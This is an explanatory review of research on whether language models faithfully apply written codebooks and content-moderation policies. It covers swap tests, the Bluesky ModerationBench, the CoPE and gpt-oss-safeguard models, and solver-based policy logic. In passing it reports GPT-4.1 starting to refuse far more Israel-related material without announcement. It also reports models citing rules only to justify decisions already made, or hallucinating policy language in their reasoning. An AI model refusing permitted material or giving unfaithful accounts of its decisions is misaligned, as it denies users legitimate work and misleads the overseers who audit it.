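Adding the codebook reduced the share of the larger model's decisions that were redirected from about 70% to 20% or less on two of the datasets. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a written codebook can govern a model's decisions, though part of the effect may come from the codebook's list of familiar category names rather than its definitions. The codebook hardly helped on the Pakistan reports, perhaps because those prompts contained 20 examples, about three-quarters of which typically had the same label. The manifesto prompts contained only eight examples, with more varied labels.

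The researchers also swapped two definitions while leaving the examples with their old labels. Mistral scored 0.370 on the Pakistan reports when measured against the new definitions. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match, the score rose to 0.739, almost as high as under the original codebook. The examples may again account for most of this result, since a nearest-neighbour vote would also follow relabelled examples. Even so, an organization that edits its written policy but keeps its old examples may find that the model still applies the old policy in many cases.

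### A better codebook in a different order

Definitions can still make a large difference when familiar names are not enough. He and colleagues' codebook puts a report of an activist announcing a hunger strike under THREATEN, a report of one carrying it out under PROTEST, and a report of one ending it after negotiations under YIELD. All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so a reader without the coding rules could easily put them all under PROTEST.

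He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight. With only the category names, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and a richer codebook with examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. When the researchers grouped the same answers into just cooperation and conflict, the models scored 0.893 with only the names and 0.914 with the richer codebook.

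Still, the models' use of the richer codebook was unstable. Reversing the order of its entries, without changing any name or definition, changed 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 reports. Accuracy only moved from 61.9% to 62.5%, because nearly as many answers became wrong as became correct. Random variation is unlikely to explain the changed answers, since the models always chose the most probable next word.

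This instability limits fidelity. A reader who interprets the codebook the same way in either order will predict one label for each report. If the model gives two different labels, the reader can match at most one of them. The reader's average fidelity over the two orders therefore cannot exceed

1 − 0.212 / 2 = 0.894

or 89.4%, however carefully the reader studies the definitions. Weng and colleagues' newer safety judges were steadier, and the largest model they tested was unaffected by rewording, so the figure may well be lower for current models.

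In He and colleagues' swap test, models using the richer codebook scored only 0.081 against the new names. The swapped codebook gave the definition of a threat the name AID, but a model using passages retrieved from that codebook still labeled the report "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" as THREATEN.

But He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove every original name from the prompt. The instructions above the codebook still said that a protest made to request something counts as PROTEST, and gave "Label: THREATEN" as an example of a valid answer. A model that kept to the old names could therefore have been following these instructions. The richer codebook's instructions used more of the original names. That might explain why it did slightly worse in this test than the short codebook, which scored 0.105.

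Mishra and colleagues' results on the Pakistan reports may have a similar weakness. They swapped the entries' names but left the text of each entry unchanged. In Halterman and Keith's version of that codebook, one entry begins, "A riot is a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups." If such an entry were placed under the name ASSASSINATION, its definition would still contain the old name, "riot."

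### Would a person follow a swapped name?

Someone who found a threat defined under the heading "aid" would probably suspect a printing error, and might reasonably keep using the word "threat". GPT-4 reacted similarly in one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, declining to answer when a definition of "contradiction" described its opposite. Neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues gave the swapped codebooks to human coders for comparison. A model that ignores a swapped name might still follow an ordinary definition, so the swap test alone can't show that ordinary definitions have no effect.

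A fairer test of ordinary definitions gives the model a sensible definition with a different boundary. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, did this with datasets of toxic comments and nine models, from Mistral with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Some definitions covered only attacks on people for their race, religion or similar characteristics, while others covered any disruptive behaviour. The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than human annotators did under the narrow definitions, and 9 to 13 points more under the broad ones. The definitions therefore changed the models' decisions in the direction their wording required.

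The effect on individual mistakes was weaker. The researchers first had each model classify comments using only the category's name, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Some of the persistent errors may be faults in the human labels, which do not always match the written definitions. One definition borrowed from another dataset produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% against 82.0%.

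Casanova and colleagues also tried to measure the label prior directly. They asked each model to say in its own words what makes content toxic, then calculated how similar the answer was to each dataset's definition. After adjusting for dataset difficulty, models tended to be more accurate when their answers were closer to the definition (a partial correlation of 0.41). The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a codebook works best when it describes what the model would have done anyway. The models' reported confidence stayed between 85 and 91% whether or not the definition fitted the dataset, so it could not be used to detect a mismatch.

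Small models also sometimes ignored ordinary clauses. Halterman and Keith describe a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding that Mistral placed in a welfare category, although its definition explicitly excluded education. In another case, the model answered "rally" for a report that contained the word but fitted the definition of a demonstration. They also varied whether the codebook included a note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and whether the document mentioned one. The model should reject the category only when both are present. Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) did poorly across the four combinations.

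Halterman and Keith's later *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes such failures to apply a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition, which a more accurate model would not fix. The order test helps isolate failures to apply a definition. Reordering the definitions doesn't make the task strange or the definitions less complete, so a change in the answer must come from how the model uses them.

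### Neutral names

Replacing each category name with a neutral one, such as LABEL_1, removes the influence of familiar names without requiring the model to call a threat "aid". If the model still performs well, the definitions must contain much of the information it needs, but if its performance drops sharply, it had been relying on the names.

In He and colleagues' tests, the models mostly maintained their performance. With the short codebook, their accuracy was 61.2% and their weighted F1 with neutral names was 0.566. With the richer codebook, the figures were 61.9% and 0.519. Models given one labelled example per category but no definitions scored only 0.152 with neutral names. Fonseca and Cohen had similarly found that, when given the definitions, the largest models did about as well with nonsense names such as "Snizzlewump" as with real names. Without definitions, GPT-3.5 often refused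 to choose, while the open models picked nonsense categories at random.

Neutral names also help show why a model doesn't follow swapped definitions. Mishra and colleagues substituted them for the familiar names in prompts whose definitions conflicted with the examples. On the protest reports, Mistral's agreement with the definitions, measured by weighted F1, rose from 0.221 to 0.480. On the Pakistan reports, it rose only from 0.370 to 0.400, so the familiar names explained little of Mistral's failure to follow the definitions there. In a separate audit of the Pakistan codebook, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model scored higher when the category "Other" kept its name than when it had an anonymous label.

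A good result with neutral names still leaves part of the label prior untested. If LABEL_1 has the definition of a protest, a model can recognize the description and apply its usual concept of a protest. It could then ignore a clause that includes or excludes supportive rallies and still label most reports correctly. The swap test has the same limitation, because it moves whole definitions between labels without changing what any definition covers. A test of whether the model follows the clause has to change the clause and check the few cases it affects.

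### Current models

The leading models of 2026 follow explicit redefinitions far better than the models in these swap tests did. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 human-written questions, each of which gives a word a new meaning that the answer depends on. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition caused the change.

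This weakens the assumption that a strong model will ignore a strange name. But a question with one redefined word is much simpler than a codebook that redefines dozens of categories. Nobody seems to have published a codebook swap test on the leading models of 2026, and the results from Mistral and Llama are a poor guide to how those models would do.

Real contracts were harder than the short questions. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, so a clause about unauthorized use of the Trademarks doesn't cover a similar name that isn't listed. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions of this kind, first without the relevant definition and then with it, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definition, it corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Not all the remaining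 errors are failures to follow the text, because some of the questions, which language models wrote, were faulty, and some definitions depended on other parts of the contract.

Wu and Xiao also compared definitions from different sources, using questions about an invented vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 69.9% correctly without a definition and 96.6% with the original one. When it wrote its own definition from general knowledge, without seeing the source, it answered 70.8% correctly. Such a definition looks like guidance but mostly repeats what the model would already assume.

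## Moderating Bluesky posts with the policy in the prompt

Social media companies already have long codebooks in their content policies, which define what users may post and list the exceptions. Palla and colleagues at Spotify describe how a company would apply such a policy by putting it in a language model's prompt, an approach called policy-as-prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as a moderator, lists the categories with the policy text for each, and ends with the item to judge. The software accepts only the listed categories as answers. When the policy changes, someone edits the prompt, while the older method would require collecting new labels and retraining the model. Platforms that use this approach typically still have human moderators oversee the model.

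Palla and colleagues tested the method on users' written requests for playlists, using GPT-4o-mini. They wrote the same policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. A concise version and one with altered punctuation had almost the same accuracy (78.97% and 78.90%) but led to different decisions on some requests, as happened when He and colleagues reversed the order of their codebook. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since Palla and colleagues don't report how often the model changed its answer when given the same prompt twice.

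Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. This would help an auditor find out when decisions shifted, but not whether a particular mistake came from the policy's wording or from how the model interpreted it. They consider this ambiguity a serious problem for accountability.

### Four thousand posts and 177 rules

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a real platform's policy with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts published in September 2026. The set is split equally among random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged, unflagged posts that closely resemble flagged ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.813, and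 a third researcher settled most of their disagreements.

The researchers divided the policy into three parts:

| Part | Rules | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11 | 242 | A short definition of each category, such as "rude" or "threat" |
| Rationale | 88 | 1,574 | Bluesky's community guidelines and the principles behind them |
| Details | 78 | 1,198 | What each category covers and what it exempts |

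Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. They also added points from Bluesky's transparency report. A language model therefore wrote much of the most specific part of the policy, but from documents rather than labelled posts.

They gave the policy to ten open models and two proprietary ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6-terra, whose sizes are undisclosed. The table shows how the proprietary models and the two best open ones performed on random posts when given the complete policy. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts.

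| System | Unsafe posts found | Safe posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

These scores are imprecise because they rest on only 24 unsafe posts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe posts found is 47 to 82% for Gemini and 4 to 31% for Bluesky's system. Gemini almost certainly finds more of what the researchers consider unsafe than Bluesky's system does, but the ranking of the models is much less certain.

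Bluesky's system also wrongly flagged no posts in this sample. F1 gives wrongly flagged and missed posts equal weight, but a platform may not. If Gemini wrongly flagged 13 of every thousand posts, it would wrongly flag about 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from ten months of 2025. Bluesky's low score may also partly reflect a different reading of its own policy, since the reference labels came from the researchers rather than Bluesky's moderators.

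Adding the details raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The details exempt, for example, crude language not aimed at a person or group. The annotators used a similar exemption when labelling, so some of the gain may come from the research team's interpretation of the policy, which shaped both the details and the reference labels.

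### Past decisions in place of rules

Majumdar and colleagues also tried a simple form of case-based moderation. They removed the rationale and details from the policy, kept the short definitions, and added ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label, along with some safe posts. When the examples were typical of their labels, Gemini scored 0.59, compared with 0.60 under the full policy. It found the same 16 unsafe posts and flagged one more safe post.

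Choosing the past decisions most similar to each new post worked worse than choosing typical ones. Averaged over the models, the share of safe posts flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. This is surprising, since similar examples had greatly improved Mistral's results on the Pakistan reports. Here, though, the prompt always included ten similar violations for every label, even when the new post was safe, which may have made harmless posts look suspicious.

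Using typical examples instead of the written policy also raised the cost of running the full benchmark, from $41 to $113 for Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 for GPT-5.6.

Replacing about 2,800 words of rules with examples had little effect on the score, which matters to an auditor. Gemma 4 gave the same label under both methods to 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had flagged. Many of its decisions must therefore depend on the short definitions and category names, which both prompts share, and on what the model had already learned about such posts. The researchers did not swap or remove the definitions, so their results can't separate these influences.

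### How many decisions the rules changed

On random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's flagging decisions and 96% of Qwen3.5's stayed the same at every level of detail in the policy. Majumdar and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but the percentages could be high even if a model's decisions changed on every doubtful post. About 97% of random posts are safe, and most of those are so plainly harmless that no version of the policy would lead a model to flag them.

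The published figures allow a better comparison. Gemma 4 changed its decision on about 5% of roughly 1,000 posts, or 50 posts. Under the complete policy it flagged only 38, so at most 38 posts can have been flagged under every version. Among posts that it flagged under at least one version, the share whose outcome depended on the version was therefore at least

50 / (50 + 38) ≈ 0.57

or 57%. The same calculation for Qwen3.5 gives about 54%. So the amount of policy text made no difference to the great majority of posts, but it decided the outcome for more than half of those that were ever at risk of a flag.

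This is evidence that the text affects decisions, but not that each clause has its intended effect. Some details narrow a category, while others widen it, for instance by counting visible underwear as sexual content. The models flagged less overall, but a longer prompt might make a model more cautious about flagging regardless of its content. A control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length would have tested this.

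### Rules cited after the decision

Majumdar and colleagues then examined which rules the models relied on. For each post that Bluesky had flagged, the model first gave its decision. In a second message, the researchers asked it to justify that decision briefly and quote the policy passages that supported it.

Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. These include 71 rules (40.1%) that neither model cited. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5.6 were similar. The policy includes rules about copyright, phishing, fake accounts and users who return after a ban, while the sample covers nine categories such as nudity, threats and self-harm. Even a perfect moderator would have had little reason to cite many of the rules, so these figures do not show that the models overlooked half the policy.

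The researchers also ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The correlation between Gemma 4's and Qwen3.5's rankings was 0.82 for posts they labeled the same way and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect different readings of the policy.

They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the rules had not affected the decisions. The citations are self-reports, written to defend a decision already made. A model that has just answered "porn" will naturally quote the definition of porn, so whether two models quote the same definition will depend on whether they gave the same answer. To find out whether a cited rule mattered, the researchers would have to delete it and classify the post again, much as Melcer and colleagues removed sections of their optimized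 prompt. They could then compare the effect with that of deleting a rule the model had not cited.

One post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 called it a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 called it safe, citing the protection for provocative political opinion. A reader who checked either citation would find the passage in the policy. Two of the researchers judged a set of such disagreements and often differed on which model had decided better (kappa = 0.27).

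Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues argue that platforms' policies increasingly consist of rules, but that the AI systems enforcing them seem to treat them as standards. Their case study is Facebook's hate speech policy, but their description also fits how the two models treated the post about punching Nazis.

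### A safety model that did not adapt enough

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further to detect unsafe content according to a fixed list of harms. On random posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in place of the list. Llama 4 Scout, the general model that Majumdar and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. The paper's main text describes the policy given to Llama Guard as complete, but an appendix mentions only the labels and details.

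Replacing Llama Guard's own list with Bluesky's policy reduced the share of verified organisations' posts that it wrongly flagged from 15.3% to 4.5%. But Llama Guard still missed many insults and much of the nudity that the policy explicitly defines. Like the models that Mishra and colleagues trained on a single codebook, it may have learned to recognise one fixed set of categories without learning to apply new ones.

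Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model built to accept different policies, did no better. It found 23 of the 24 unsafe posts in the random sample but flagged 34% of the whole sample, for an F1 of 0.13. The benchmark did not include CoPE or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, two other models intended to follow any policy they receive.

### Replacing an expert's section with a model's

A more direct way to measure what a piece of policy contributes is to replace only that piece. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with the advertising policy of Taboola, a company that places ads on websites. The study tested Deep Policy Research, a system in which a language model compiles a policy from web pages.

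The system starts with a one-sentence description of a category. Llama 3.3 70B writes search queries, extracts possible rules from the pages it finds, discards irrelevant rules and merges duplicates. It then groups the rules into sections and searches again for whatever seems to be missing. The policy is finished after three rounds. As in rule induction, the result is a set of plain-language rules that one model writes and another applies, but here the model writing the rules never sees labelled examples.

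Taboola's experts had written a section for each category of forbidden ad. Wu and colleagues removed or replaced one section at a time and had GPT-4o (size undisclosed) judge ads in that category. The table shows the F1 scores the paper reports.

| Category | No section | One sentence | Model's section | Experts' section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
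| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative images | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive content | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

For exploitative images, the model's section provided about 90% of the improvement that the experts' section did. For financial claims it provided only 29%:

(0.597 − 0.500) / (0.833 − 0.500) ≈ 0.29

The scores are consistent with test sets of just 77, 114, 87 and 28 ads, in the order of the table. If those are the actual sizes, the experts' section on misleading claims improved the result by only two ads, while their section on financial claims improved it by 38.

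The result for financial claims is strong evidence that written rules can govern decisions. Changing one section of the policy, with the executor and the other sections held fixed, made the difference between 0.50 and 0.83. The researchers attribute the gap to company-specific requirements about disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find. The experts' rules on offensive content are also peculiar in places, and include a ban on sensationalized stories about the Amish. GPT-4o could not have inferred such a rule without the text. A section compiled from public sources is more likely to repeat rules the executor would apply anyway.

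Three senior content reviewers rated each compiled rule for clarity, relevance and usefulness to the company. Of the four advertising categories, they rated the financial rules highest on average on all three scales, although those rules left the largest gap to the experts' section. The ratings were not very reliable, since the reviewers agreed about the financial rules no more than chance would predict. Still, a rule can be clear and relevant without supplying the information the executor lacks.

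Some compiled rules were bad. One rule for sexual content was that such messages often use fewer first-person pronouns and more second-person ones. The model had taken this from a student newspaper's report on how sex offenders write to decoys. The cue is spurious because an ordinary message full of "you" and "your" is not sexual, but anyone who reads the rule can spot the problem. The rule may have done little harm, since the policy containing it changed the F1 for sexual content by no more than 0.01 on a public set of moderation examples, with either Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion) as the executor. All the models in this study are old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones.

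### Whether a prompt can govern

In July 2026, Neumann and colleagues argued, partly on technical grounds, that a policy in a prompt cannot by itself guarantee how a platform is governed. The developer's instructions outrank the platform's, and users can write posts that manipulate the model. The developer's filters can also override the policy. In the ModerationBench tests, Google's own filter blocked some requests to Gemini before the model could answer, so the platform's policy had no effect on those posts. Among posts that Bluesky had flagged, the filter blocked 0.7% in one of the tests with written instructions and 11.4% in a test with examples.

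A developer can also change the model while the platform's prompt stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce passages from Wikipedia and found that GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel in August 2025, without any announcement. They measured refusals rather than moderation decisions, but a platform that applies its policy with a model hosted by another company also risks unannounced changes in the model's behavior.

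Neumann and colleagues see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself. Volunteers who argue over difficult posts learn how their rules work and revise them as the community changes. If a model makes the decisions, the volunteers lose that experience, and they may start wording rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, and they conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

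The models already outperform the system Bluesky uses, which offers no guarantee either. For example, that system flags an image for self-harm when Hive's score reaches 0.96, so an image that scores 0.95 passes even if the violation is clear to a person. If a model finds five times as many unsafe posts as this system, rejecting it for being imperfect seems unreasonable.

The reply is convincing about average performance, but it doesn't answer much of the critique. Hive was Bluesky's automated moderator when people wrote the posts in ModerationBench, so they had little reason to manipulate a language model. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do once users adapted to them. A high F1 score also doesn't give anyone grounds for an appeal. But Neumann and colleagues ran no experiment, so their paper cannot show how often these problems would occur.

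Regulators also have to choose between reading a prompt and testing its effects. A July 2025 US executive order allows companies selling language models to the federal government to disclose a system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality. Under the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers give evaluators the system prompt. In a review of research on such prompts, Neumann and colleagues note that the US guidance gives no method for testing whether a prompt works, and that the EU code does not require a record of later changes to it. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a requirement but the system's behavior does not.

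The same illusion could arise in a single appeal. Suppose a platform flags the post about punching Nazis and sends its author the rule against promoting violence. The author can dispute that reading of the rule, and a human moderator can consider the objection. But if the model only used the rule to justify a decision it had already made, rewriting the rule might not change the next decision.

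## Making the text binding: contradictory policies, logic and precedents

Developers have tried several ways to make sure that rewriting a rule changes the next decision. Some train a language model on examples that it can label correctly only by using the policy's text. Others use the language model only to prepare the case, and an ordinary program then decides it by applying the rules or counting the votes of similar past cases.

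### Opposite labels for the same post

Mishra and colleagues' swap tests suggested that a model trained on a single policy can learn the labels without using the policy's text. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to block this shortcut in *CoPE* by training a model on many policies that contradict one another. Their model, also called CoPE, is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. It receives a policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it does not.

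Suppose two invented hate speech policies both forbid saying that a protected group should lose its rights. The broad policy protects groups defined by religion or age, while the narrow one protects only groups defined by religion.

| Post | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody over 70 should be allowed to vote" | 1 | 0 |
| "No Methodist should be allowed to vote" | 1 | 1 |
| "Nobody over 70 came to the meeting" | 0 | 0 |

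A model that ignores the policy gives the first post the same answer both times, so it must be wrong once. If s is the share of posts whose correct label differs between the two policies, the best accuracy such a model can reach is

1 − s/2

or 83% in this example, where s is one third. If s were only 5%, the model could reach 97.5% without reading either policy, and training would do little to make it read them. The method therefore needs many posts on which the policies disagree.

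A model might also learn only how strict a policy sounds, and flag more posts under the stricter-sounding ones. For each of seven subjects, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy and four others, from very permissive to very strict, each in different words. For some subjects they then made three to five more versions of each policy by deleting a subcategory or definition and leaving the rest unchanged. Versions of the same policy sound almost equally strict but require different labels for some posts.

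Deleting a clause is also a good test of a finished model. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took unsafe conversations and removed from the policy only the rules that each one broke, so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. A model trained on custom policies can therefore be worse at following a single clause than a smaller general model. *LPG* did not test CoPE, whose training includes such deletions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar test for images, scoring whether the decision on an image changes when the policy does.

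### Binocular labeling

If a policy is vague, a model can do well in training by relying on what the policy's words usually mean. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted policies so clear that independent readers would label the same texts almost identically. They also avoided criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

To find unclear passages, they developed binocular labeling, which compares two wordings of the same policy. A person drafts the policy, and Claude 3 Opus paraphrases it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of texts under both versions. People then review only the texts that received different labels, decide which label fits the policy better, and revise the unclear passages. They repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

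This saves a lot of work, but it misses any error that both versions share. If GPT-4 uses a definition of a threat other than the policy's under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews them. CoPE would then learn GPT-4's label prior as though it were the policy. The 0.9 threshold also measures only one tool's consistency, which is weaker evidence that a policy is clear than agreement among people would be.

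### CoPE's results

The table shows F1 scores by harm area. The 2025 figures come from Chakrabarti and colleagues, who did not report drug sales or violent threats separately. The 2026 figures come from their company Zentropi's model card for *CoPE-B-A4B*, a larger successor with 25 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active at a time. The two tests used different labels and policies, so the scores are not directly comparable between years.

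| Harm area | CoPE (2025) | GPT-4o (2025) | CoPE (2026) | CoPE-B (2026) | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 91% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 77% | 80% | 58% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 95% | 81% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| Drugs | – | – | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| Violence | – | – | 76% | 75% | 66% |

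The toxic speech scores are the most informative, because CoPE's makers define toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of the posts it flagged were not violations, compared with 24% for CoPE-B. This suggests that GPT-5.4 applied a broader definition of toxicity.

Zentropi also tested Gemma 4, the model it built CoPE-B from, without the extra training. The training raised the average F1 from 76% to 81%. F1 rose 15 points on toxic speech and 12 on violence but fell 5 on drugs and 6 on sexual content. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with Zentropi's way of writing policies, since it wrote both the training and test policies, though no policy appears in both sets.

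The makers ran all these tests themselves. In 2025 they used one outside hate-speech dataset, Ethos, on which CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. But Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of harms, scored 83%, so a model hardly needed to follow a custom policy to do well. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, checked CoPE-B's speed in May 2026 and wrote that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for such models. Majumdar and colleagues left CoPE out of ModerationBench, and there seems to be no independent test of its accuracy.

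Such a test would need to check whether a model can pass without reading the policy. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes a benchmark of 300 items that includes pairs designed to expose this shortcut. On one group of items, a simple classifier given only the request scored 73.3%, above the 41.7% ceiling the researchers had set.

CoPE's training makes it more likely that editing a clause will change the right decisions, but nothing guarantees this for any particular post. CoPE outputs only a single digit, so a user whose post it flags cannot learn which clause was responsible.

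### Reasoning over a supplied policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. The model reads a policy and a text, writes its reasoning and then gives a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a policy.

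OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if its labels are right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general model from which OpenAI built the larger version scored 32.5%, GPT-5 scored 43.2% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

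The measure is strict because a model must label a text correctly under every policy. If it does so under each policy with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability pᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 93% with ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models.

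According to the technical report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, so posts they don't select are never checked against the written policy.

The reasoning is also an unreliable record of how the policy was applied. OpenAI did not train the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning, partly to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinations, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A moderator who copies the reasoning into a reply to an appeal could cite a rule that the platform never wrote.

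In an independent test, gpt-oss-safeguard had great difficulty with policies whose rules depend on one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation violated. The table shows how often each model named exactly the violated rules, first when it read the whole policy and then when it judged one rule at a time.

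| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | Safeguard 120B, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| About 33 rules in an invented vocabulary | 12.9% | 0.2% | 12.1% | 8.0% |

On the policies with exceptions, judging one rule at a time raised the Safeguard model's score from 2% to 42%. The model could apply most rules when given each one with the relevant context, but it could not work out how 29 of them fit together. A platform using this method would first have to record which exceptions belong to which rules.

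The invented vocabulary prevented the models from relying on their existing associations with words such as "fraud". Scores fell sharply even when the models judged rules separately, so policy length cannot be the only cause. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the reference labels, which other language models produced by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample of these labels agreed with more than 90% of those they checked.

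OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) still offered policies written for it. On Zentropi's 2026 test, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 75% and the original CoPE 80%, although Zentropi makes CoPE. As with CoPE, the only evidence that gpt-oss-safeguard follows a policy is its scores on such tests.

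### A solver for the rules

A program that applies the rules can offer a real guarantee. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy once into a logic program, a list of formal rules and exceptions. For each new case, a second language model fills in a form with the relevant facts, without seeing the policy. A solver, which is an ordinary program, then works out what follows from the facts and the rules. In the notation used for the spam filter,

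I(h)(x) = S(T(h), E(x))

where T translates the policy h, E extracts facts from the case x, and S is the solver.

Suppose an airline charges $35 for the first bag and $45 for the second on domestic flights. On international flights, the first bag is free and the second costs $100. Any bag over 23 kilograms costs another $100. A passenger flies from Wuhan to Portland with bags of 20 and 26 kilograms, so the correct fee is $0 + $100 + $100 = $200.

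A language model that answers directly from the policy might overlook the weight limit, use the wrong line of the price list or add the fees incorrectly. With a correct program and correct facts, the solver makes none of these errors. But if the model that fills in the form records the flight as domestic, the solver charges $35 + $45 + $100 = $180.

In the experiments, Granite 4.1, with 8 billion parameters, made such an error when it recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, so the solver calculated a total of $2,249 for the ticket and bags instead of $2,314. The model made the same mistake with flights involving Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. A clerk could find this error by looking at the form, without knowing the fees, whereas a direct answer of $2,249 would not show what went wrong.

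Nair and colleagues compared their method with putting the policy in the prompt. Besides Granite, they used gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Task | Policy in the prompt | Extracted facts and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–7% | 31% |
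| Basketball salary rules | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

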